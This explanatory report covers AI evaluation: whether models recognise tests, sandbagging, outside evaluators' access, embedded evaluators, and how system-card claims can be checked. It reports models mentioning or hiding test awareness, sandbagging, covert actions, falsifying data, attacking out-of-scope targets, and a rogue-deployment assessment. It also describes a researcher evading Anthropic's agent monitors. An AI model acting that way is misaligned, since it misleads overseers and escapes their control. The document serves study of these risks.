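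Researchers can more easily measure whether a model recognises or mentions tests than whether it behaves differently because of them. They can show it transcripts and ask which come from tests, or search its reasoning for remarks about testing. To measure a change in behaviour, they need to know what the model would have done if it had believed the same situation was real, which they can't observe directly.

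### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and had nine leading models classify each one as a test or real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

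Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 12 newer models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the request seemed to come from a real need, and counted the answers that suggested a test. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger open models recognise tests better.

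Small differences between models may come from the method. Questions chosen to suit one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08. The real transcripts also came from several models, and Li and colleagues found that every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. A model may therefore be reacting partly to writing style.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how well models spot tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. This assumes that the question doesn't make the model more likely to suspect a test, which they could only partly control for, and that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that hides other abilities might also hide its ability to spot tests.

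### How often models mention a test

Developers usually report how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. They have a second model read the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flag passages that treat the conversation as a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that in about 13% of automated test conversations, the model wrote that it suspected a test.

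Evaluation awareness can become more common during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) discusses Apollo Research's work with OpenAI, where the rate rose from about 2% to 20.6% during one experimental run of reinforcement learning. Some models reasoned about what "the grader" wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". OpenAI calls such reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for players using knowledge from outside the game.

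The figures for 2026 models vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research and from OpenAI's own tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two Claude models.

| Model | Tests | Share in which it mentioned being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 11.0% |
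| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, simulated coding work | 9.6% |

Astra's rate was about five times as high in Apollo's scenarios as in OpenAI's simulated coding work, so a single figure is hard to interpret without a description of the test. In other settings, models rarely mention testing. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

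A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than Opus 4.5, but when AISI asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 had a detection rate of 45.5%, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also gives a higher rate for Opus 4.6, at 80% compared with 72%, citing the same system card but presumably a different measure.

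One plausible but unproven explanation for unspoken awareness is that training has taught models to make their written reasoning look good. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought of Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have produced reasoning that looks good to a monitor but omits some of what influenced the model.

Researchers have also looked in models' internal activity for unspoken awareness of being tested. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Anthropic found signs of it in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, whereas the model mentioned being tested at a rate of only 0.8%. Another Anthropic method, which turns internal activity into sentences, found signs of awareness 16% of the time, even though the model never mentioned it.

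### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers, and added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. Telling a model about a test can therefore change its behaviour, but a model's own vague suspicion that it is being tested might have less effect.

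Apollo and OpenAI tested the effect of suspicion more directly by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its thoughts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. Testers who relied on the original 13.2% rate would have underestimated the problem by almost half, but they would still have noticed it, because o3 often misbehaved even when it suspected a test.

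Researchers can also use a method called steering to change a model's internal activity. They give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in the setting, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and record the activity that each produces. They use the average difference to estimate the internal signal for "this is a test". They then weaken or strengthen that signal while the model works and see how its behaviour changes.

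When Anthropic weakened Opus 4.6's internal signal that it was being tested, it found "modest increases" in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The same intervention made Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception and power-seeking. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, adds that the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

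Even these increases may not reflect real use. Anthropic suggested that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would also consider this when a real criminal made a request, and weakening the signal would remove a protection that normally works.

Other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing mentions of testing had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. They also cite experiments in which steering changed behaviour in different directions in different models. The model's beliefs about the purpose of the test may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models were more likely to comply with a request when they reasoned that the test was about their capabilities.

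Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it misbehaves because it believes its environment is simulated. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. But a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still do harm, because other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking harmful actions.

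### Making tests more realistic

Testers can try to remove the clues that reveal a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If a real task would make the model just as suspicious, the test is still a fair guide to how the model would handle that task. Testers need to reduce the second kind, such as suspicion caused by a fake file system, because it would disappear in real use.

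OpenAI simulated coding work using the same approach as in its forecasts from ChatGPT conversations, but with 54,218 tasks that employees had given its models. Astra and Sol each wrote a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. A judge comparing Astra's new version with the original picked the new one as real 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect simulation.

Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol in this simulation. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unstated awareness still might.

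Models recognise some scenarios as tests so easily that testers no longer trust the results. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model clearly recognised them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an external evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

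Apollo had a similar problem with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days for its tests.

### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly on it, which is called sandbagging. A developer could then release a capable model with the safeguards of a weaker one. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Apollo also found that goals in the instructions strongly influenced the model's deceptive behaviour, so the result shows that GPT-5 can sandbag but not how often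 it would in an ordinary test.

Sandbagging is difficult to detect because a low score looks the same whether the model can't do the task or won't. Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic measured this difficulty in the contest between two teams that also tested ways of drawing out hidden abilities. The searchers had 160 person-hours to examine five models by reading transcripts, changing prompts and looking at internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. At each stage, they estimated the chance that each model was sandbagging:

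| Model | What it was really doing | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Not sandbagging | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Not sandbagging | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Not sandbagging | 95% | 95% |

The searchers classified one of the five models correctly in the first stage and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling them all harmless. In the first stage, they were confident that Cedar was the only model a developer should release.

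False alarms were as much of a problem as missed cases. The other team had given some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so its scores looked suspiciously low for its apparent size. Taylor and colleagues explain that an internal detector for deception did better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But double negatives also triggered it, and the searchers didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

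The contest doesn't provide general detection rates, because it involved one team of searchers and only ten models, including five in a practice round. It may also have been unusually hard, since the researchers had trained Cedar and Oak to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that sandbagged without being trained or told to might reveal this in its chain of thought, although it might also resist efforts to draw out its abilities. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

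### Apollo's case for looking inside models

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests based only on a model's outputs will soon be too weak to support claims about loss of control, where people can no longer control an AI system. A deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and then act differently after release. Reading the chain of thought helps only while models write down their suspicions that they are being tested, and Apollo expects more capable models to conceal them better. It concludes that evaluators should assume test awareness affects every output-only test, and that they need access to models' internal activity and the ability to steer it.

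*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of this argument formally. It argues that behaviour within a test cannot show whether a model that depends on test cues does so by accident, because it overfitted to them in training, or strategically, because it pursues different goals when nobody is testing it. This limits what such tests can prove, but it doesn't show that any current model has a hidden goal.

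One objection is that internal signals are hard to interpret. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal of being tested in all six open models they studied, but its strength barely predicted whether a model would mention a test, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that different measures of awareness were only weakly correlated, so evaluators who rely on one measure may miss what another would show.

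Donnelly and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning the test in its reasoning. This let them check internal detectors against a visible label. They tried ten simple detectors and two kinds of more complex method, and none predicted the symbol reliably.

The label is imperfect, though, because the model may have learned to react to exam questions more than to testing in general. With a prompt that reinforced the training, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to the MMLU exam but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. Although the researchers had built the detectors on the original model, before the extra training, they considered this an easier case than real unspoken awareness because the clues were so obvious.

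The other main objection is that natural cases of sandbagging are rare. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained or prompted to hide something, or from invented scenarios that gave models a reason to. Some of this behavior may also come from sycophancy rather than scheming, with the model acting as researchers seem to want. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), strengthening internal features linked to flattery raised a model's awareness of testing about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. The test score would be misleading either way, but a developer would need a different remedy for sycophancy than for a hidden goal.

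Apollo's advice to assume that awareness affects every output-only test is stronger than the evidence supports, because several experiments found little or no effect on behaviour. The objection about interpretation is weaker against steering than against detecting awareness in a single conversation, because evaluators who steer a model don't need to know which conversations it recognised as tests. They can compare its average behaviour with and without the signal weakened, then repeat the comparison with random changes of the same size to check that any difference comes from the signal itself.

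## What outside testers are allowed to see and do

External evaluators can look inside a model or steer it only if its developer lets them. Charnock and colleagues found no public record, up to January 2026, of outsiders testing a closed model (one that stays on its developer's servers) with full access to its internals. They divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

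### Access to the model

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the product that customers use. Safeguards can hide what the model would do without them, and request limits can keep the sample small. By the time the tests find a danger, customers already have the model.

Black-box access before release lets testers send prompts and read the outputs, but not examine the model's internal workings. A developer can still give these testers much more access than ordinary users have. It can switch off its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It can also show testers the chain of thought and provide checkpoints from different stages of training.

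Testers can better distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability when they can use a helpful-only version of the model with the classifiers off and read its chain of thought. If that version answers 50 questions about dangerous viruses and gets them all wrong, the results are evidence of a gap in its knowledge. The chain of thought may show whether the model lacked the answer or stopped working on the question.

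However, black-box testers will probably miss a backdoor, or an ability that only an unusual prompt would bring out.

Grey-box access also gives testers a partial view of the system's internals. They may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose it gives the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%. A black-box tester who asks ten times could easily see one right answer or five, but a grey-box tester can read the 30% directly. Testers may also see how the classifiers respond to each prompt, and they may be able to fine-tune the model on their own data. Without fine-tuning, they may miss abilities that prompts don't bring out.

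With white-box access, testers can see and change all of the model's internal activity. They can use gradients, which show how a small change to the model's input or internals would affect its output. Gradients let them search systematically for a change that produces harmful behaviour, instead of guessing at prompts. Testers can also look for internal signs of deception and fine-tune the model towards any goal they choose.

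Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which white-box methods revealed dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. Those studies used open models, so it is uncertain how much the methods would add for the most capable closed models. Internal signals are also hard to interpret, as the sandbagging contest showed.

### Information about the model

Four kinds of information help testers decide what to test and how to read the results:

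| Information | What testers can do with it | What they may miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Work out which dangerous subjects the model may have learned | An ability they had no reason to test for |
| Tools, instructions and settings | Test the model as customers will use it | A danger that comes from a tool, not from the model alone |
| The developer's own test results | Compare methods and look into conflicting results | A low score that comes from a poor test |
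| Safeguards | Aim their attacks at likely weak points | A weakness the developer already knows about |

Developers can share any of these in more or less detail. The least detailed option is a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such a statement might alert testers to a serious conflict, but they can't check it. Even when the results do agree, both sets of tests may have missed the same thing.

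Anthropic shared more when METR reviewed one of its risk reports in 2025. METR (2025) lists three kinds of nonpublic evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees.

Confidential evidence can make a review better informed but harder for anyone else to check. In early 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used its models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence because they can't check it themselves.

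### Time to test

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outsiders have often had much less:

| What outsiders examined | Who | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release | Apollo Research and AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | Apollo Research | Three days |
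| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | METR | Three weeks |
| OpenAI's agents, after the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood Research | Six days |

The 20-day figure applies to tests of a model, so it can fairly be compared only with the first two rows, both of which fall far short of it.

Testers who have only a few days can run the tests they already have and try some obvious prompts. They usually can't design a new test, build scaffolding for the model or repeat a run that went wrong. Suppose a test takes two days and the testers then find from the records that a faulty tool ruined it. They could fix the tool and start again if they had 20 business days, but with only three days they would have to publish a doubtful score or none.

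Giving testers more time means developers' staff have to support them for longer, and it may delay a release. The model may also change enough in four weeks that customers get a different version from the one outsiders tested. Testers could switch to a newer checkpoint partway through, but would then have to repeat some of their work.

The three parts of access depend on one another. A team with three days can do little with permission to fine-tune a model, and it can't read hundreds of pages of internal reports. Token probabilities can make up for some lost time, because testers need fewer samples. But some missing access can't be replaced. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor would be very hard to find with black-box access, even if testers had the full training data.

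### What counts as appropriate access

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Developers can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
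| Access to the model | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, checkpoints and the chain of thought | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier responses | Adds full access to internal activity, gradients and classifiers |
| Information | Outline of training topics and internal tests, and how the safeguards work | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and test transcripts |
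| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

The external tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too short to meet even AL1. But some evaluators have had some of the access AL2 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details such as known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for the largest developers.

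Their levels are an interpretation of the code, which they acknowledge others could read differently. They had to rely on public information, so developers may already give some evaluators more access than the levels suggest.

If "best practice" means whatever leading developers already accept, they can also keep the standard low by all refusing the same kind of access. The code avoids this problem for testing time by specifying a number of days. It is also fairly specific about monitoring after release, when developers must give evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards and let them read the chain of thought. It is much vaguer about what testers should be able to see inside a model before release.

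### Models that outsiders see too late

Some risks arise before outside testers get access to a finished model, however generous that access is. Developers use their most capable models in-house, often before public release, to write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models. If outsiders test a model only because it is about to be released, they may never examine one that stays inside the company.

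Some problems arise during training and become harder to see by the end. For example, a model may at first write openly about gaming its tests, then learn to leave this out of its reasoning. A tester given only the final checkpoint would see nothing wrong. Access to earlier checkpoints could let the tester see the behaviour grow and then seem to vanish, which would be a reason to investigate.

Developers check their own training and models for problems, but they don't catch them all. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that Anthropic reviews its training tasks for ones that might reward power-seeking. Anthropic acknowledges that some bad tasks got through and that it hasn't measured how well the review works. Its automated tests also found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly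 inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders who test a model only through a remote connection also can't assess the conditions it runs under, such as the permissions a company gives it and how closely staff monitor it.

AISI has argued for testing throughout a model's life: when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when a developer adds a tool or starts to offer fine-tuning, and when outside research makes existing models more capable. This would catch some risks earlier, but the developer would have to tell evaluators each time.

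METR tried assessing whole companies instead of single models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether a "rogue deployment" was possible, meaning a set of AI agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

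METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so even a careful assessment needs repeating. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers regular assessments of a company far more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale.

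In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or evaded the monitors with modest effort. METR described one weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems, so an outsider with only remote access would have been unlikely to find it.

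The result is less alarming because the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR believes they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. Current models do their hardest reasoning in a chain of thought that monitors can read, so METR judged that it would be very hard for these models to disable or fool the monitors. This reassurance lasts only as long as models need to write down their plans.

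### Evaluators inside the companies

The researcher at Anthropic was an early embedded evaluator, someone from outside with employee-like access to a developer's systems, documents and staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, want all leading developers to host such evaluators. They propose that the evaluators first examine how a company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models stay aligned during training and use.

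Evaluators would test the live systems, interview the people who run them, and read internal records such as incident logs. They would use each source to check the others. For example, a policy might require staff to review every serious alert within an hour, while the logs show that reviews take two days and an engineer explains that nobody works on alerts at weekends.

The GovAI proposal favours having evaluators work permanently at the developer, because developers change their models and monitoring so often that a one-off review soon goes out of date. The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and US bank examiners work permanently at the largest banks. If evaluators can't stay permanently, the proposal recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Reviews that require the developer's agreement are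 weaker evidence, since it may agree mainly when it expects a good result. Regular reviews are also flawed because a company that knows the date can prepare for it.

Short visits can limit what outside investigators learn. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, but stayed for six, spread over three visits. The investigators could not send prompts to the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to analyze that they had to give much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

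In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too. Neither promise settled what evaluators could see or publish.

The AI Evaluator Forum sets standards for external evaluation. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and to be able to talk to staff one-to-one and contact the company's board directly. It also asks developers to host several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company. The forum intends these conditions to add to wider access for independent researchers, not replace it.

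### Who decides what evaluators publish

The hardest point to settle was what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* also describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

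The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that removing confidential information was its standard practice. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

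A week later, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
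| First | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction as long as they don't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

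These terms meet several of the forum's conditions, but METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its internal design). The last exclusion could matter because METR used information about architecture in its May report to conclude that the companies' most capable models could not reason through many steps without writing them down. This supported its view that monitoring the chain of thought was likely to work. If Anthropic changed the design so that a model could reason at length without writing down the steps, METR might not learn of the change unless Anthropic chose to mention it.

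Anthropic's other partnerships are more limited. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing a serious finding, though it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review. In September, Anthropic also announced a partnership with Faculty, an AI company that is part of Accenture, but had not yet settled the terms.

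How much redactions matter depends on what they remove and whether readers know about them. Sato, who co-wrote METR's report on GPT-5, later listed what the published version left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of it affected METR's conclusions. METR didn't need the four companies' approval to publish the Frontier Risk Report, but it removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

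OpenAI had broader rights over the report on the Hugging Face attack. It could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that, in making some of their choices, they had considered that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting evaluators in after an incident.

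The GovAI proposal would have evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. Developers could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but they could not remove a finding just because it made them look bad, and evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Unresolved problems would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then to the board. METR's public report on its three weeks at Anthropic describes no such process for escalating problems, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

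### The developers' case against wider access

Developers have good reasons to limit access, and theft is the most serious. Evaluators who connect remotely need passwords or digital keys, which attackers can steal if the evaluator's security is weak. According to work by Hurel and colleagues, cited by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, attackers might then copy the model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a backdoor. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse harmful requests, to help with a cyberattack.

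Deeper access can reveal trade secrets even if nobody steals the model. Testers can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Embedded evaluators may also overhear conversations or learn how engineers solve problems, and take that knowledge to a rival. Publishing a precise account of how to get past a safety classifier could also help future attackers.

Evaluators also take up staff time. Someone has to set up their accounts, supervise their work, answer questions and check reports for sensitive details. This work often falls to the same security and safety specialists who are preparing the release. Lawyers worry that once an outsider has a document, a court may order its disclosure, as one did with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

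Many of these risks have known remedies. A developer can let testers examine a model's internals through an interface that never sends them the weights. Developers can keep the most sensitive material in their own offices, on company laptops that record what evaluators open. Evaluators can agree to wait before joining a competitor. A similar rule in US banking bars some senior examiners for a year from paid work for banks they have supervised.

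Evaluators can protect what developers send them. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes how METR restricts which devices can log in and which programs can run on its computers. METR's researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to access.

Evaluators may need only a small sample of the most sensitive training material. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that training tasks are valuable to competitors mainly in bulk, so evaluators could examine a random selection on site. A developer could also start by running an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints. Apollo Research suggests that an outside reviewer could study sensitive details of a training run and report only the conclusion. It concedes that developers will always know more about their own training runs, but argues that evaluators can build expertise in detecting scheming by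 working with several companies.

Giving evaluators access may add little risk of a leak if many employees already have the same access. If 200 people at a company can see a set of systems, six evaluators would increase that number by only 3%. Employees can also often move directly to a competitor, which evaluators may have agreed not to do. But this comparison understates the risk from evaluators who work at several developers, because each new client could benefit from what they learned at the last one. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk, but it would also require more of the few people qualified to do the work.

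Tight security can keep an assessment from finding problems. One measure under discussion would have company employees observe embedded evaluators. This would make leaks less likely, but staff may be less frank about a weak safeguard when a colleague is listening. METR has asked for private interviews. Strict limits on what evaluators can open also hinder them, because investigating an unexpected finding often requires access to a system that nobody listed in advance.

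Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because some test questions must stay private for the tests to remain valid (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). A developer that records everything an evaluator types gets a copy of those questions, which could end up in its next model's training data.

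## What developers publish about risks

Most people will never test a model before release or see its developer's work from the inside, so they have to judge its risks from what the developer publishes. The main source is the system card, which can exceed 200 pages and still leave out the information a reader needs to check a particular claim.

### What makes a claim checkable

Suppose a developer writes that its new model can't meaningfully help a novice make a virus. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know:

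- the test, meaning what the developer asked the model or the novices to do
- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the elicitation, including the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of tries
- the raw result, with its margin of error
- the threshold, meaning the result that would have led to a different conclusion
- the reasoning that connects the result to the claim

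A published test score can be useless without the human baseline or the refusal rate. Even a score of 12% would be alarming if trained virologists score 10%, but it would mean little if the model had refused most of the questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how this works in practice. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, but with fewer restrictions and only for vetted users. Anthropic claims that it has not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Most of the six parts are at least partly there:

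| Part | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Test | Staff experience, an index of benchmark scores, internal measures of the pace of research, and CoBench, a set of real engineering problems from Anthropic's past |
| Version | The final one, according to the summary of results |
| Elicitation | An outline for CoBench, in which the model gets old code, logs and messages, with details left to an earlier report |
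| Raw result | An index score of 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and a chart of CoBench scores, but no examples of staff experience and few of the internal measures |
| Threshold | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation |
| Reasoning | The model is not close to replacing staff, and Anthropic sees no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI |

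The threshold and the reasoning are unusually clear, but readers can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic gives most weight to its staff's experience. It says in general terms that the model has weaknesses, such as stating guesses as facts and ignoring key instructions, but quotes no specific cases. To judge the pace of research, it relies partly on internal measures, many of which it considers sensitive and removed from the public version of its August risk report. The CoBench result is easier to interpret because Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%, the minimum Anthropic expects from a model that could replace its researchers, but that minimum is Anthropic's own estimate.

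METR also tested the model, with 10 business days of access, and concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This supports Anthropic's claim but doesn't confirm it. METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, and it used one source of information that it couldn't disclose.

Readers need to know which version of the model Anthropic tested to judge how confident to be in its biology conclusions. The summary states that Anthropic ran all the evaluations on the final version, but the biology section explains that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would have lowered them. Red-teamers also mostly used the earlier version. They found weaknesses, including poor strategic judgement, that helped persuade Anthropic that the model can't replace the rare experts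 needed to develop a new biological weapon. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the earlier version, but it saw similar ones in the final model, so it kept its conclusion with modestly less confidence.

Even when every part is present, the reasoning can be weak. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique of an earlier card, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, partly because the AI systems judging the model came largely from the same family and may agree because they share its assumptions. The critique also calls the card thorough and honest about its limits and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

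### How true numbers can mislead

A developer can mislead readers without publishing a false number. Suppose it treats a model as dangerous if the model scores 50% or more on a test. The model would average 52% over many runs, but the scores vary with a standard deviation of four percentage points. A single run therefore has about a 31% chance of falling below 50%. If the developer tests five nearly identical checkpoints and publishes only the lowest score, the chance that the published score is below 50% is:

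1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84

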